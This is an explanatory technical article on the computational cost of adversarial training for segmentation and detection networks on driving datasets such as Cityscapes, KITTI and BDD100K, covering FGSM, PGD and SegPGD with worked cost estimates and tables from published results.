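# The computational cost of adversarial training on driving datasets such as Cityscapes, KITTI and BDD100K

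## What is adversarial training, and what do the driving datasets contain?

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. During training, a program alters images slightly so that the network gets them wrong, and the network then learns from the altered images with their correct labels. Altering the images takes extra computation throughout training. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, which give a single label to a whole picture. Self-driving cars need networks with more detailed outputs, which mark where the road ends or where a pedestrian stands. Researchers often train and compare such networks on Cityscapes, KITTI and BDD100K, three public collections of road images.

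### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model gets it wrong. *Single-step Adversarial Training for Semantic Segmentation* (Wiens and Hammer, 2022) shows one made from a Cityscapes street photograph. The network in the paper assigns a class, such as road or car, to every pixel. The attack can change each pixel value by at most 0.03, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The original and altered photographs look the same to a person, but the network's predictions for them are completely different.

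The perturbation limit, written ε, is the largest change the attack may make to any pixel value. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers often write the limit as a fraction such as 8/255, about 0.031. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue), and the limit applies to each separately.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation for why such small changes matter. They started with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the model has *n* inputs and its weights have an average size of *m*. An attacker who moves every input by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the total by ε × *m* × *n*. Each input changes only slightly, but the total effect grows with the number of inputs, and a full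 Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million of them. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

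Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label and θ is the network's weights. The perturbation δ is the set of changes to the pixel values, and the condition under the maximum keeps each change between −ε and +ε. The loss *L* grows as the network's output gets worse, and 𝔼 is an average over the data.

The inner maximization holds the weights fixed and searches for the permitted change δ that raises the loss on one image the most, as an attacker would. The outer minimization looks for weights that make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. Ordinary training solves the same outer problem, but with δ fixed at zero.

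Wiens and Hammer use the same objective for a network that labels every pixel, except that *L* is the average of the losses at all the pixels. A single perturbation of the image therefore has to increase the loss across the whole scene.

If training could bring the true maximum loss close to zero, no permitted change would fool the network on those images. In practice, nobody can compute that maximum for a large network. An attack finds a perturbation with a high loss, but it may not be the highest. A network that has learned to withstand a weak attack can therefore still fail against a stronger one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the starting point by running their attack from 100,000 random points around the same image. The final losses were close together. However, they used small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, so this is only indirect evidence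 about road scenes.

The outer minimisation also needs a justification, because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, implies that training can ignore this change. Training can find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and compute the ordinary weight update on the altered image. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues still relied on it because the adversarial loss fell steadily in their experiments.

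### How FGSM and PGD alter an image

Both of the standard attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For every pixel value, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of the full permitted size in that direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

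Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient before each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol Π stands for clipping, which moves any value beyond the perturbation limit back to that limit. PGD-K means PGD with K steps. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual version for segmentation, which starts by adding a random amount between −ε and +ε to each value. The basic iterative method (BIM), which Wiens and Hammer used for their street scene, follows the same rule but starts from the unaltered image.

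One step on a single pixel value shows the arithmetic. Take a value of 102 out of 255, which is 0.400. With a limit of 8/255, or 0.0314, the attack may move it anywhere between 0.3686 and 0.4314. Suppose that the random start and the earlier steps have brought it to 0.425, and that the gradient for this value is now +0.0003. The size of the gradient plays no part. Its sign is positive, so a brighter pixel means a higher loss, and the attack adds the step of 0.01 to get 0.435. That is 0.035 above the original and so over the limit, and clipping brings it back to 0.4314. With a gradient of −0.0003 the value would have dropped to 0.415, and clipping would have left it alone. (A further clip keeps every value between 0 and 1, which only matters for pixels that are almost black or almost fully bright.)

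One gradient computation gives the sign for every value in the image, so the attack changes them all at once. Starting from the original image, a value needs four steps of 0.01 to reach the limit of 0.0314. FGSM covers the same distance in one step, using only the gradient at the original image. That gradient can be misleading further out because a deep network's loss does not change linearly with its input. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can change direction.

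### Why the examples must be made afresh

A perturbation exploits one particular set of weights, so a dataset altered once and saved can stop being adversarial as training changes the weights. In the linear model, suppose a high total favours the correct answer and the weight on one input is +0.2. The attack lowers that input. If training later changes the weight to −0.1, the lowered input raises the total, and the saved perturbation now helps the model answer correctly.

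Adversarial training uses examples generated to fool the current version of the model. The program loads a batch of images, attacks them with the weights frozen, updates the weights on the altered images and then discards those images. When the same original image comes up again, the attack starts over, and in the procedure of Mądry and colleagues it starts from a new random point. Each attack step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, which multiplies the computation needed for training.

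Researchers differ on how much of the training data to alter. Mądry and colleagues replaced every image with its adversarial version. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the original and adversarial versions equal weight in the loss, while Gu and colleagues split each batch in two and attacked only one part. A method's adversarial share is the fraction of each batch that it makes adversarial. Keeping some unaltered images in the batch helps protect clean performance, meaning the score on ordinary images.

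### The three driving datasets

The datasets serve two main tasks here. In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel. In object detection, it draws a box around each object and classifies it.

| Dataset | Task | Training images | Resolution (width × height) | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cityscapes | Segmentation | 2,975 | 2048×1024 | A class for each pixel; 30 classes, of which 19 count towards the score |
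| KITTI | Detection | 7,481 | About 1240×376 | Boxes around objects in eight classes |
| BDD100K | Detection | 70,000 | 1280×720 | Boxes around objects in 10 classes |
| BDD100K | Segmentation | 7,000 | 1280×720 | A class for each pixel; 40 classes |

Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues recorded street scenes in 50 cities, most of them in Germany, and avoided heavy rain and snow (*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, 2016). The dataset has 2,975 finely labelled training images, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, plus 20,000 images with only rough outlines. The organisers withhold the test labels. An attack normally needs the correct labels to compute its loss, so the 500 validation images are the natural choice for outside researchers measuring robustness.

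KITTI was recorded in and around Karlsruhe, and sources differ on its size and resolution. *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun, 2012) describes an object benchmark of 12,000 images, while the project's benchmark page, *Object Detection Evaluation*, now lists 7,481 images for training and 7,518 for testing. The 2012 paper gives a resolution of 1240×376, but only for the images in its depth and motion benchmarks. According to *Vision meets Robotics* (Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, 2013), the exact size depends on the calibration of the cameras and averages about half a megapixel. Other sources quote 1242×375, but the difference is too small to affect any estimate of the computation required.

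*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) is much larger. Its team collected 100,000 videos of 40 seconds each from drivers in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other regions, with roughly as many at night as by day. For detection, they labelled one frame per video with boxes, and 70,000 of these frames are for training. For segmentation, they labelled frames from only 10,000 of the videos, and 7,000 of those are for training. Two results on BDD100K can therefore come from training sets that differ tenfold in size.

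Cityscapes and KITTI contain relatively few images. MNIST, the set of handwritten digits on which Goodfellow and colleagues tested adversarial training, has 60,000 training images, about 20 times as many as Cityscapes. Cityscapes is small partly because finely labelling each image took more than an hour and a half on average, which comes to over 4,400 hours for the training set alone.

The datasets compare very differently by pixel count than by image count. MNIST's 60,000 images are 28×28 pixels each, so together they have about as many pixels as 22 Cityscapes images. The Cityscapes training set has about 6.2 billion pixels, close to the 6.5 billion of the BDD100K segmentation set and well above KITTI's 3.5 billion. The BDD100K detection set has about 65 billion. These totals are for the images as stored, and a training run may use fewer pixels per image. For instance, Wiens and Hammer randomly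 resized the Cityscapes images and then cropped them to 712×712 pixels.

### How researchers score the two tasks

The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class, it compares the pixels that the network gave to that class with the pixels that really belong to it:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* counts the pixels that the network correctly assigned to the class, *FP* those it wrongly assigned to the class, and *FN* those of the class that it missed. If a test set has 1,000 pedestrian pixels, and a network finds 800 of them but also marks 200 pixels of pavement as pedestrian, its IoU for pedestrians is 800/1,200, or 67%. The mIoU is the average over all the scored classes, so a rare class such as bicycles counts as much as the road surface, even though it covers far fewer pixels. Cordts and colleagues warn, however, that large, nearby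 objects dominate the IoU within a class.

Detection uses mean average precision (mAP). A detector gives each box a class and a confidence. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the box around a real object of that class by enough, again measured by intersection over union. In the KITTI paper of 2012, the overlap must exceed 50%, and a second box on the same object counts as an error. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Accepting boxes of lower confidence tends to raise recall and lower precision. Average precision summarises precision across levels of recall for one class, and mAP is the mean of average precision over the classes.

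The required overlap can change mAP a great deal. Some benchmarks average the result over ten overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%, which is much stricter than using 50% alone, so two mAP figures are comparable only if they use the same thresholds. Reports of robust performance, the mIoU or mAP on attacked images, also need to name the attack and give its number of steps and perturbation limit.

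## How much computation does an iterative attack add to training?

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues wrote in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) that a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long to train as an ordinary one. The range is wide because training time depends mainly on the number of attack steps, and the image classifiers they had in mind used between two and thirty. In 2022, Wiens and Hammer trained a segmentation network on Cityscapes with a three-step attack and measured an increase of only 46%. Simple counting explains much, but not all, of the difference between these figures.

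### Counting the passes

A pass is one forward and one backward computation through the network for one image. The forward computation produces a prediction and its loss, and the backward computation finds the gradients of that loss. Ordinary training makes one pass per image and uses the gradients to update the weights.

PGD-K needs a fresh gradient at each of its K steps, so it makes K passes before training can begin on the image. The weight update takes one more pass on the finished adversarial example, for a total of K+1. Shafahi and colleagues give this count for classifiers, and Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, give the same one for segmentation. If training attacks only a share *p* of the images, the average cost per image, relative to ordinary training, is

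$$C = 1 + pK$$

Attacking every image with FGSM doubles the computation needed for training, while PGD-3 multiplies it by 4 and PGD-7 by 8. Attacking only half the images lowers these factors to 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5.

Some papers leave out the last pass. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, describe adversarial training with N attack steps as typically N times slower than standard training. For seven steps the difference is small, but for a single step that rule would imply no extra cost at all. Elsewhere in the same paper they count an epoch of FGSM training as equal to two ordinary epochs, which agrees with the formula. (An epoch is one run through the whole training set.)

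The formula gives the cost of one epoch, and a robust network may need more epochs than an ordinary one. For that reason, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats K+1 as a minimum for the whole training run. Croce and colleagues had to train their segmentation networks for more epochs than usual to get satisfactory robustness. If a network needs eight times the computation per epoch and twice as many epochs, training takes sixteen times as much computation in total.

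### Why an attack step costs less than a training pass

The count above assumes that every pass takes the same amount of computation, which slightly overstates how much the attack adds. At each layer, the backward computation normally finds one gradient for the layer's weights, which training uses to update them, and another for the layer's input, which is used to continue the calculation in the preceding layer. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, finding each gradient takes about as much arithmetic as the forward computation, so a training pass takes about three times as much arithmetic as the forward computation alone.

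An attack changes the pixels and leaves the weights alone, so it can skip the weight gradients. That leaves one forward computation and a backward computation of about the same size, or two thirds of a training pass:

$$C = 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\,pK$$

Training with PGD-3 on every image now takes 3 times as much computation as ordinary training instead of 4 times, and PGD-7 takes 5.7 times as much instead of 8.

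The factor of two thirds is approximate. Epoch AI found that the backward pass takes close to twice the arithmetic of the forward pass in deep convolutional networks with large batches, but that the ratio can range from 1 to 3 in other settings. The factor also does not apply to the first layer of any network, because an attack needs the gradient with respect to the pixels, which ordinary training does not compute. At that layer, an attack step takes no less computation than a training step, though this makes little difference in a network with fifty layers.

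*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) checked its computation count with software that tallies arithmetic operations. Its classifiers trained on PGD-10 examples with TRADES, a loss that uses both the original and the altered image. The ten attack steps came to about 20 forward computations and the loss to another 6. The paper puts the total at about 27, which is 9 times the 3 that ordinary training takes. By the formula, the same attack with the plain adversarial loss would come to 23, so TRADES adds about 17%. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) puts the increase from TRADES at 8% for ten steps and 30% for a single step.

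Researchers still count computation this way. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) uses the same figure of 27 to estimate the computation needed to adversarially train image classifiers. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) leaves out the weight gradients in the same way when it counts attack steps on language models.

### From passes to pixels

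A convolutional network repeats the same arithmetic at every position in an image, so doubling the number of pixels roughly doubles the computation in each pass. To compare epochs across datasets, one can roughly estimate the computation in each by multiplying the number of pixels in the training set by how many times more computation the attack requires.

The table does this for full-size images, assuming every image is attacked. The lower figure in each range uses the two-thirds rule, and the higher one counts full passes. The last row shows ImageNet for comparison. Researchers train many classifiers on this collection of about 1.28 million photographs, usually at 224×224 pixels.

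| Training set | Ordinary epoch (billion pixels) | With PGD-3 | With PGD-7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI | 3.5 | 10–14 | 20–28 |
| Cityscapes | 6.2 | 19–25 | 35–50 |
| BDD100K segmentation | 6.5 | 19–26 | 37–52 |
| BDD100K detection | 65 | 194–258 | 366–516 |
| ImageNet at 224×224 | 64 | 193–257 | 364–514 |

Cityscapes has about 430 times fewer images than ImageNet but only about 10 times fewer pixels. An epoch of PGD-7 on Cityscapes therefore takes somewhat less computation than an epoch of ordinary training on ImageNet, if the network does the same arithmetic per pixel. The BDD100K detection set has about as many pixels as ImageNet, and PGD-7 training on it processes around half a trillion pixels per epoch.

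Timings from an image classifier give a rough idea of the added training time. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) reports results for a 50-layer network trained on 257,735 ImageNet images. Ordinary training for 150 epochs took 17.7 hours on two V100 GPUs. The PGD-7 run did not finish, but the paper estimates that it would have taken 127.5 hours. These times work out to about 55 billion pixels processed per GPU-hour for ordinary training and 7.6 billion for PGD-7.

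At those rates, a single V100 would need about 7 minutes for an ordinary epoch of full-size Cityscapes images and 49 minutes with PGD-7. For KITTI the times would be 4 and 28 minutes, and for the BDD100K detection set 1.2 and 8.5 hours. Nobody measured these times on driving data, and they are probably too low, because segmentation networks in particular often keep finer detail in their later layers than classifiers do and so need more arithmetic per pixel. Newer GPUs would be faster.

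### Why more GPUs help only up to a point

Each attack step starts from the image the previous step produced, and the weight update uses the final image. A PGD-7 batch therefore takes eight sequential rounds of computation, however many GPUs are available.

Attacks on different images in a batch can run in parallel, so extra GPUs shorten each round by dividing the images among them. Wiens and Hammer used batches of 16, so a seventeenth GPU would have no image to work on. A single image or network can be split between several GPUs, but they would then have to exchange results during every forward and backward computation. Larger batches would also occupy more GPUs, but would mean fewer weight updates per epoch.

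Training classifiers on small images leaves more room for iterative attacks. The largest case that Shafahi and colleagues describe is an ImageNet network that another team trained against PGD-30, using 31 times the computation of ordinary training. That team split each batch of 4,096 images across 128 GPUs, or 32 per GPU.

Goodwin and colleagues measured how much the extra hardware helps. They kept the batch at 256 images and moved from two GPUs to eight:

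| Training on the ImageNet subset | Hours on 2 GPUs | Hours on 8 GPUs | GPU-hours on 2 | GPU-hours on 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 17.7 | 8.4 | 35 | 67 |
| One step | 39.8 | 12.9 | 80 | 103 |
| PGD-7 | 127.5 (estimate) | 38.8 | 255 | 310 |

With four times as many GPUs, PGD-7 training ran 3.3 times as fast. Total GPU time rose by about a fifth, which would have made the training more expensive on GPUs rented by the hour. The speedup was less than fourfold partly because GPUs work less efficiently on small batches. When Goodwin and colleagues timed the attack on one GPU, each further cut in the batch size saved less time than the one before.

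Ordinary training gained even less from the additional GPUs, speeding up by a factor of only 2.1. A likely reason is that the GPUs have to combine their weight gradients before each update, once per batch, with or without an attack. The attack steps need no such exchange, so adversarial training spends a larger share of its time on work the GPUs can do independently.

PGD-7 took 4.6 times as long as standard training when both ran on eight GPUs. The paper's conclusion that it takes roughly twice as long is based on comparing PGD-7 on eight GPUs with standard training on two.

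### Memory and mixed precision

More attack steps take more time but hardly any more memory, so peak memory is about the same for PGD-10 as for PGD-2. In each step, the program stores every layer's output during the forward pass because the backward pass needs it. After computing the gradient, the program can discard these outputs, keep only the altered image, and reuse the space for the next step.

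Image size makes a large difference because the stored outputs grow with the number of pixels. The first layer of ResNet-50, a common backbone, halves the width and height of the image and produces 64 values at each remaining position. For one 224×224 image, that layer produces about 0.8 million values, or 3.2 megabytes at four bytes each. For one full Cityscapes image, it produces 34 million values, or 134 megabytes, and the other layers add more. A GPU that can hold dozens of ImageNet pictures may have room for only one or two whole street scenes. Such small batches make it harder to use each GPU efficiently, and a team that wants batches of 16 may need several GPUs just for the memory.

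Mixed precision saves memory by storing numbers in two bytes instead of four wherever the calculation allows. It also saves time on many GPUs, which have circuits that process the shorter numbers faster. When Wong and colleagues used it on ImageNet with four consumer GPUs, training time with FGSM fell from 14.6 hours to 12.1, a saving of 17%. The time for the "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues, which gets the gradients for the weights and the pixels from the same backward computation, fell from 52.2 hours to 38.8, or 26%.

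These savings are useful but small compared with a factor of 8. Mixed precision also speeds up ordinary training, so it reduces total training time but has little effect on the ratio between adversarial and ordinary training.

Segmentation may need extra care because its gradients can become so small that a 16-bit number rounds them to zero. The loss is an average over all the pixels, so in a crop of half a million pixels each one contributes about two millionths of the total. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so it would not change a pixel value whose gradient is zero. The usual remedy is to multiply the loss by a large constant before the backward computation, which leaves the signs unchanged. Wong and colleagues had no such trouble on small images, but they did not test this risk for segmentation, which is inferred from the arithmetic.

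### Counted cost and measured cost

The table below gives training times measured in four papers, relative to ordinary training, as a check on the two formulas. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of 32×32-pixel photographs for classification, and PASCAL VOC is a set of everyday photographs with a label for each pixel.

| Paper | Dataset | Attack | Share attacked | Full passes | Two-thirds rule | Measured |
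| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shafahi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | PGD-2 | All | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | PGD-7 | All | 8.0 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Wong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | FGSM | All | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Wong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | PGD-7 | All | 8.0 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Goodwin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | One step | All | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Goodwin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | PGD-7 | All | 8.0 | 5.7 | 7.4 |
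| Wiens and Hammer | PASCAL VOC | FGSM | Half | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 |
| Wiens and Hammer | PASCAL VOC | BIM, 3 steps | Half | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.98 |
| Wiens and Hammer | Cityscapes | FGSM | Half | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| Wiens and Hammer | Cityscapes | BIM, 3 steps | Half | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.46 |

Wong and colleagues did not list a time for ordinary training, so the baseline in their rows is an epoch of the "free" method, which takes about as long as an ordinary epoch.

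Most of the classifier measurements lie between the two counts. The PGD-7 time of Wong and colleagues matches the count of full passes almost exactly. Their program may have calculated the weight gradients at every attack step and then discarded them, which is easy to do by accident because some training software calculates every gradient by default. The two-thirds rule applies only to programs that skip these gradients, so a team should check that its own code does.

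Wiens and Hammer attacked half of the images, so counting full passes predicts 50% more training time for FGSM and 150% more for three-step BIM. On PASCAL VOC they measured 31.8% and 98.2%. The two-thirds rule predicts 33% and 100%, so it explains these results on its own. It doesn't explain their Cityscapes results, where training the same network with the same attacks took only 12.5% and 45.9% longer, less than half of what the rule predicts.

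Loading the images is the most likely cause, but this is an inference because the paper reports only percentages and doesn't break down the time. The program has to read, decode and prepare each image before the network can process it. Wiens and Hammer randomly resized, rotated and blurred each image before cutting out the crop for the network. A Cityscapes image has 2.1 million pixels, and resizing could double its width and height, bringing it to 8.4 million, while the crop had 0.5 million. This preparation happens once per image, regardless of the number of attack steps, so if it already makes ordinary training slow, the attack adds a smaller percentage.

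The difference between the two datasets fits this explanation. PASCAL VOC photographs are typically about 500×375 pixels, so a Cityscapes image has roughly 11 times as many pixels to load. The network's crops had only 2.3 times as many pixels (712×712 against 472×472). Switching to Cityscapes therefore added far more work to the loading than to the passes through the network.

The measurements also give a rough idea of how long the loading would have to take. If ordinary training on Cityscapes consists of passes plus some fixed work, and each attack step takes two thirds as long as a pass, the FGSM result implies that the fixed work takes up 62% of ordinary training time, and the BIM result implies 54%. These figures are close but not equal, so the model is missing something. Programs usually prepare the next batch while the GPU works on the current one. Some of the first attack step may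 have filled time that the GPU would otherwise have spent waiting, which would explain why that step added 12.5 percentage points while the next two added about 17 each.

Low GPU utilisation and communication between GPUs explain the result less well. Epoch AI measured utilisation between 30% and 75% for most of the networks it tested, but larger crops normally keep a GPU busier, and a poorly used GPU would slow the attack steps as well as the weight update. Communication could add a fixed amount of time to ordinary training. Because the network and batch size were the same for both datasets, that time should have been a smaller share of the total on Cityscapes, where each batch took more computation. Communication could account for the result only if Wiens and Hammer used more GPUs for the larger crops.

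Timing the training again with a few hundred crops prepared in advance and kept in memory could show whether loading is the cause. If it is, the extra time for three-step BIM should rise from 46% to about 100%, because ordinary training would take less time while the attack would take as long as before. A team with a faster loading system should therefore expect a higher percentage than Wiens and Hammer reported, even though its training would finish sooner.

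## Why does segmentation need more attack steps, and can a better attack reduce them?

The extra computation adversarial training requires grows with the number of attack steps, and segmentation networks need more steps than classifiers do. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which fooling a segmentation network took more than 100 attack steps. At 100 steps, attacking half of the images would take 51 times as much computation as ordinary training, counting full passes. In practice, researchers train with two to seven steps, and several have designed attacks intended to make each step more effective.

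### One perturbation for half a million labels

An attack on a segmentation network has to change the labels of as many pixels as it can, 100,000 or more per image according to Croce and colleagues, whereas an attack on a classifier has to change only one label. For each 712×712 crop that Wiens and Hammer used for Cityscapes, the network makes about 507,000 predictions, and the attack can adjust about 1.5 million input values, or three per prediction. An attack on an ImageNet classifier working at 224×224 can adjust about 150,000 values to change a single prediction.

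In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, all the small input changes add up to a single total, whereas in segmentation the same inputs contribute to many totals. A change that moves one pixel's prediction towards a wrong label may move another's back towards the right one.

Neighbouring pixels of road tend to change label together, so the attack does not have to solve half a million separate problems. But these links can also make the attack harder. A segmentation network uses a pixel's surroundings to label it, and Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* that this context can smooth out the effect of a perturbation.

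The loss also doesn't fully match the attacker's goal. An attack on a classifier succeeds once the image's label is wrong, and raising the loss makes that more likely. A segmentation attack normally raises the average loss over all the pixels. That average can keep rising without any more pixels changing label, because the loss on a wrong pixel has no upper limit. Gu and colleagues therefore judged an attack's progress by the share of pixels it had made the model misclassify.

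### Why pixels that are already wrong dominate the update

The usual loss for a pixel is the cross-entropy, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The network computes *p* from one score per class, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is −(1 − *p*). The size of this gradient weights the pixel's influence on the update, so a pixel with *p* = 0.9 has a weight of 0.1, while a pixel with *p* = 0.05, which the network already gets wrong, has a weight of 0.95.

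For example, suppose the attack changes one input value that affects two pixels, A and B. Raising the value lowers the correct class's score at A and raises the correct class's score at B by half as much. The scores of the other classes stay the same.

| | Pixel A (correct) | Pixel B (already wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the correct class, *p* | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Strength, 1 − *p* | 0.10 | 0.95 |
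| Change in the correct class's score when the input rises by one unit | −1 | +0.5 |
| Contribution to the gradient of the loss | +0.10 | −0.475 |

The contributions add up to −0.375, so PGD lowers the input value. This makes the prediction for pixel B more wrong, which gains the attacker nothing, and makes the correct prediction for pixel A more secure. Raising the value would have helped the attacker. Because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, it takes a full step in the wrong direction.

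Croce and colleagues prove a more general version that covers the scores of all the classes. With *N* classes, the length of a pixel's gradient obeys

$$\frac{N}{N-1}(1-p)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u L\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p)^2 + (1-p)$$

where *u* is the pixel's set of scores. Both bounds rise as *p* falls, so the most confidently wrong pixels have the most influence. For the 19 scored classes of Cityscapes, the length is between 0.10 and 0.33 at pixel A and between 0.98 and 1.36 at pixel B. The wrong pixel is thus about 3 to 13 times as influential as the correct one.

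Even a few wrong pixels can outweigh all the others. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary PSPNet, a widely used segmentation network, labels 95.3% of pixels correctly on the Cityscapes images used in its tests. Suppose that out of 100 pixels, 95 are correct with *p* = 0.99 and 5 are wrong with *p* = 0.05. The correct pixels have a combined strength of 0.95, and the wrong ones 4.75. This imbalance exists before the attack begins, and it tends to grow as more pixels become wrong. When Gu and colleagues tracked an attack on a PASCAL VOC network, the wrong pixels supplied most of the total loss.

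Extra steps help because the misclassified pixels do not determine the gradient's sign at every input value. Where the correctly classified pixels determine it, small changes add up over many steps until some of those pixels change label. But even many steps may not make up for a poor loss function. Matyasko and colleagues ran several attacks for 300 steps each on a Cityscapes network trained with DDC-AT, an earlier adversarial training method, with a perturbation limit of 1/255. Plain cross-entropy left 16.2% of the pixels correctly classified, while an attack that ignored the misclassified pixels left 2.7%.

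### How SegPGD reweights the pixels

SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the steps and clipping of PGD and changes only the loss. Each step goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the current image and compare its predictions with the correct labels.
2. Split the pixels into those that the network gets right and those that it gets wrong.
3. Multiply the loss of the correct pixels by 1 − λ and the loss of the wrong pixels by λ.
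4. Use the gradient of this weighted loss for an ordinary PGD step.

The weight λ depends on the step number *t* and the total number of steps *T*:

$$\lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

SegPGD's weight on misclassified pixels is zero at the first step, so only correctly classified pixels contribute to the loss. The weight then rises to 0.17 and 0.33 in a three-step attack, and by about 0.07 per step to 0.43 in a seven-step attack. It never reaches 0.5, the value at which both groups would have equal weight and SegPGD would become ordinary PGD.

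In the two-pixel example, the weighted gradient is 0.10 × (1 − λ) − 0.475 × λ, which is positive when λ is below 0.174. If the probabilities stayed the same, SegPGD would move the input in the useful direction for the first two steps of a three-step attack, or the first three steps of a seven-step attack.

Gu and colleagues found that keeping λ at zero, so that the attack ignores wrong pixels throughout, works less well than raising it gradually, because ignored pixels can return to their correct labels. A small fixed weight, such as 0.1 or 0.3, has a similar weakness, since most pixels are already wrong late in an attack and must be kept wrong while the rest are changed. Raising λ puts more weight on creating new errors early in the attack and on preserving existing ones later. Two curved schedules did about as well as the linear one, so the exact shape seems to matter little.

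SegPGD's reweighting adds almost no computation. Each attack step already includes a forward pass, and SegPGD uses the predictions from that pass to separate correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones. A three-step SegPGD attack therefore needs the same number of passes as PGD-3.

### What SegPGD achieved in training on Cityscapes

Gu and colleagues trained PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone on Cityscapes, using a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a step size of 0.01. They attacked half of each batch. They used the weighted loss only to make the adversarial examples, and updated the network's weights with ordinary cross-entropy. The table gives mIoU in per cent, averaged over two training runs.

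| Training attack | Passes per image | Unaltered images | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-40 | PGD-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 73.98 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 2.5 | 71.28 | 28.79 | 17.30 | 9.29 | 3.95 |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 2.5 | 71.01 | 33.52 | 25.23 | 19.22 | 13.04 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 4.5 | 69.85 | 26.00 | 24.75 | 23.86 | 22.80 |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 4.5 | 70.21 | 27.13 | 25.56 | 24.29 | 23.13 |

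With three steps, SegPGD raised the score under PGD-100 from 3.95 to 13.04 with no extra computation, but the gain was only 0.33 points with seven steps. Gu and colleagues don't report the spread between their runs, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

Going from three steps to seven with plain PGD raised the PGD-100 score by 18.85 points. SegPGD achieved 9.09 of those points, about half, without the additional steps, but the other half still required them. An epoch over the 2,975 Cityscapes training images takes about 7,400 passes with three steps and 13,400 with seven, which is 80% more computation. By the two-thirds rule for attack steps, the increase is 67%.

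SegPGD's gain over PGD nearly disappears at seven steps for one network on Cityscapes, but this may not hold elsewhere. On PASCAL VOC, the gain rose from 0.60 points with three steps to 2.26 with seven, again for PSPNet under PGD-100. A likely reason for the smaller gain on Cityscapes is that a longer attack can recover from bad steps, though this doesn't explain the PASCAL VOC results. Three steps of 0.01 can cover only half of the permitted range of 0.06, so one step in the wrong direction wastes a third of the attack's movement. Seven steps can cross the whole range with one left over.

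The choice of test attack also changes the ranking. Three-step SegPGD training scores higher than seven-step training under PGD-10, 33.52 to 27.13, but 10 points lower under PGD-100. Even PGD-100 may be too weak a test. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) combined several stronger attacks and found no robustness left in the models they had trained with SegPGD on half-adversarial batches.

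### Attacking only the backbone

SegPGD is designed to make each attack step more effective. Another way to save computation is to do less of it in each step. A network such as PSPNet consists of a backbone, which turns the image into a grid of features, and a head, which turns those features into a label for each pixel. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Halmosi and Jelasity, 2023) proposed an attack called CIRA (cosine internal representation attack) that runs only the backbone.

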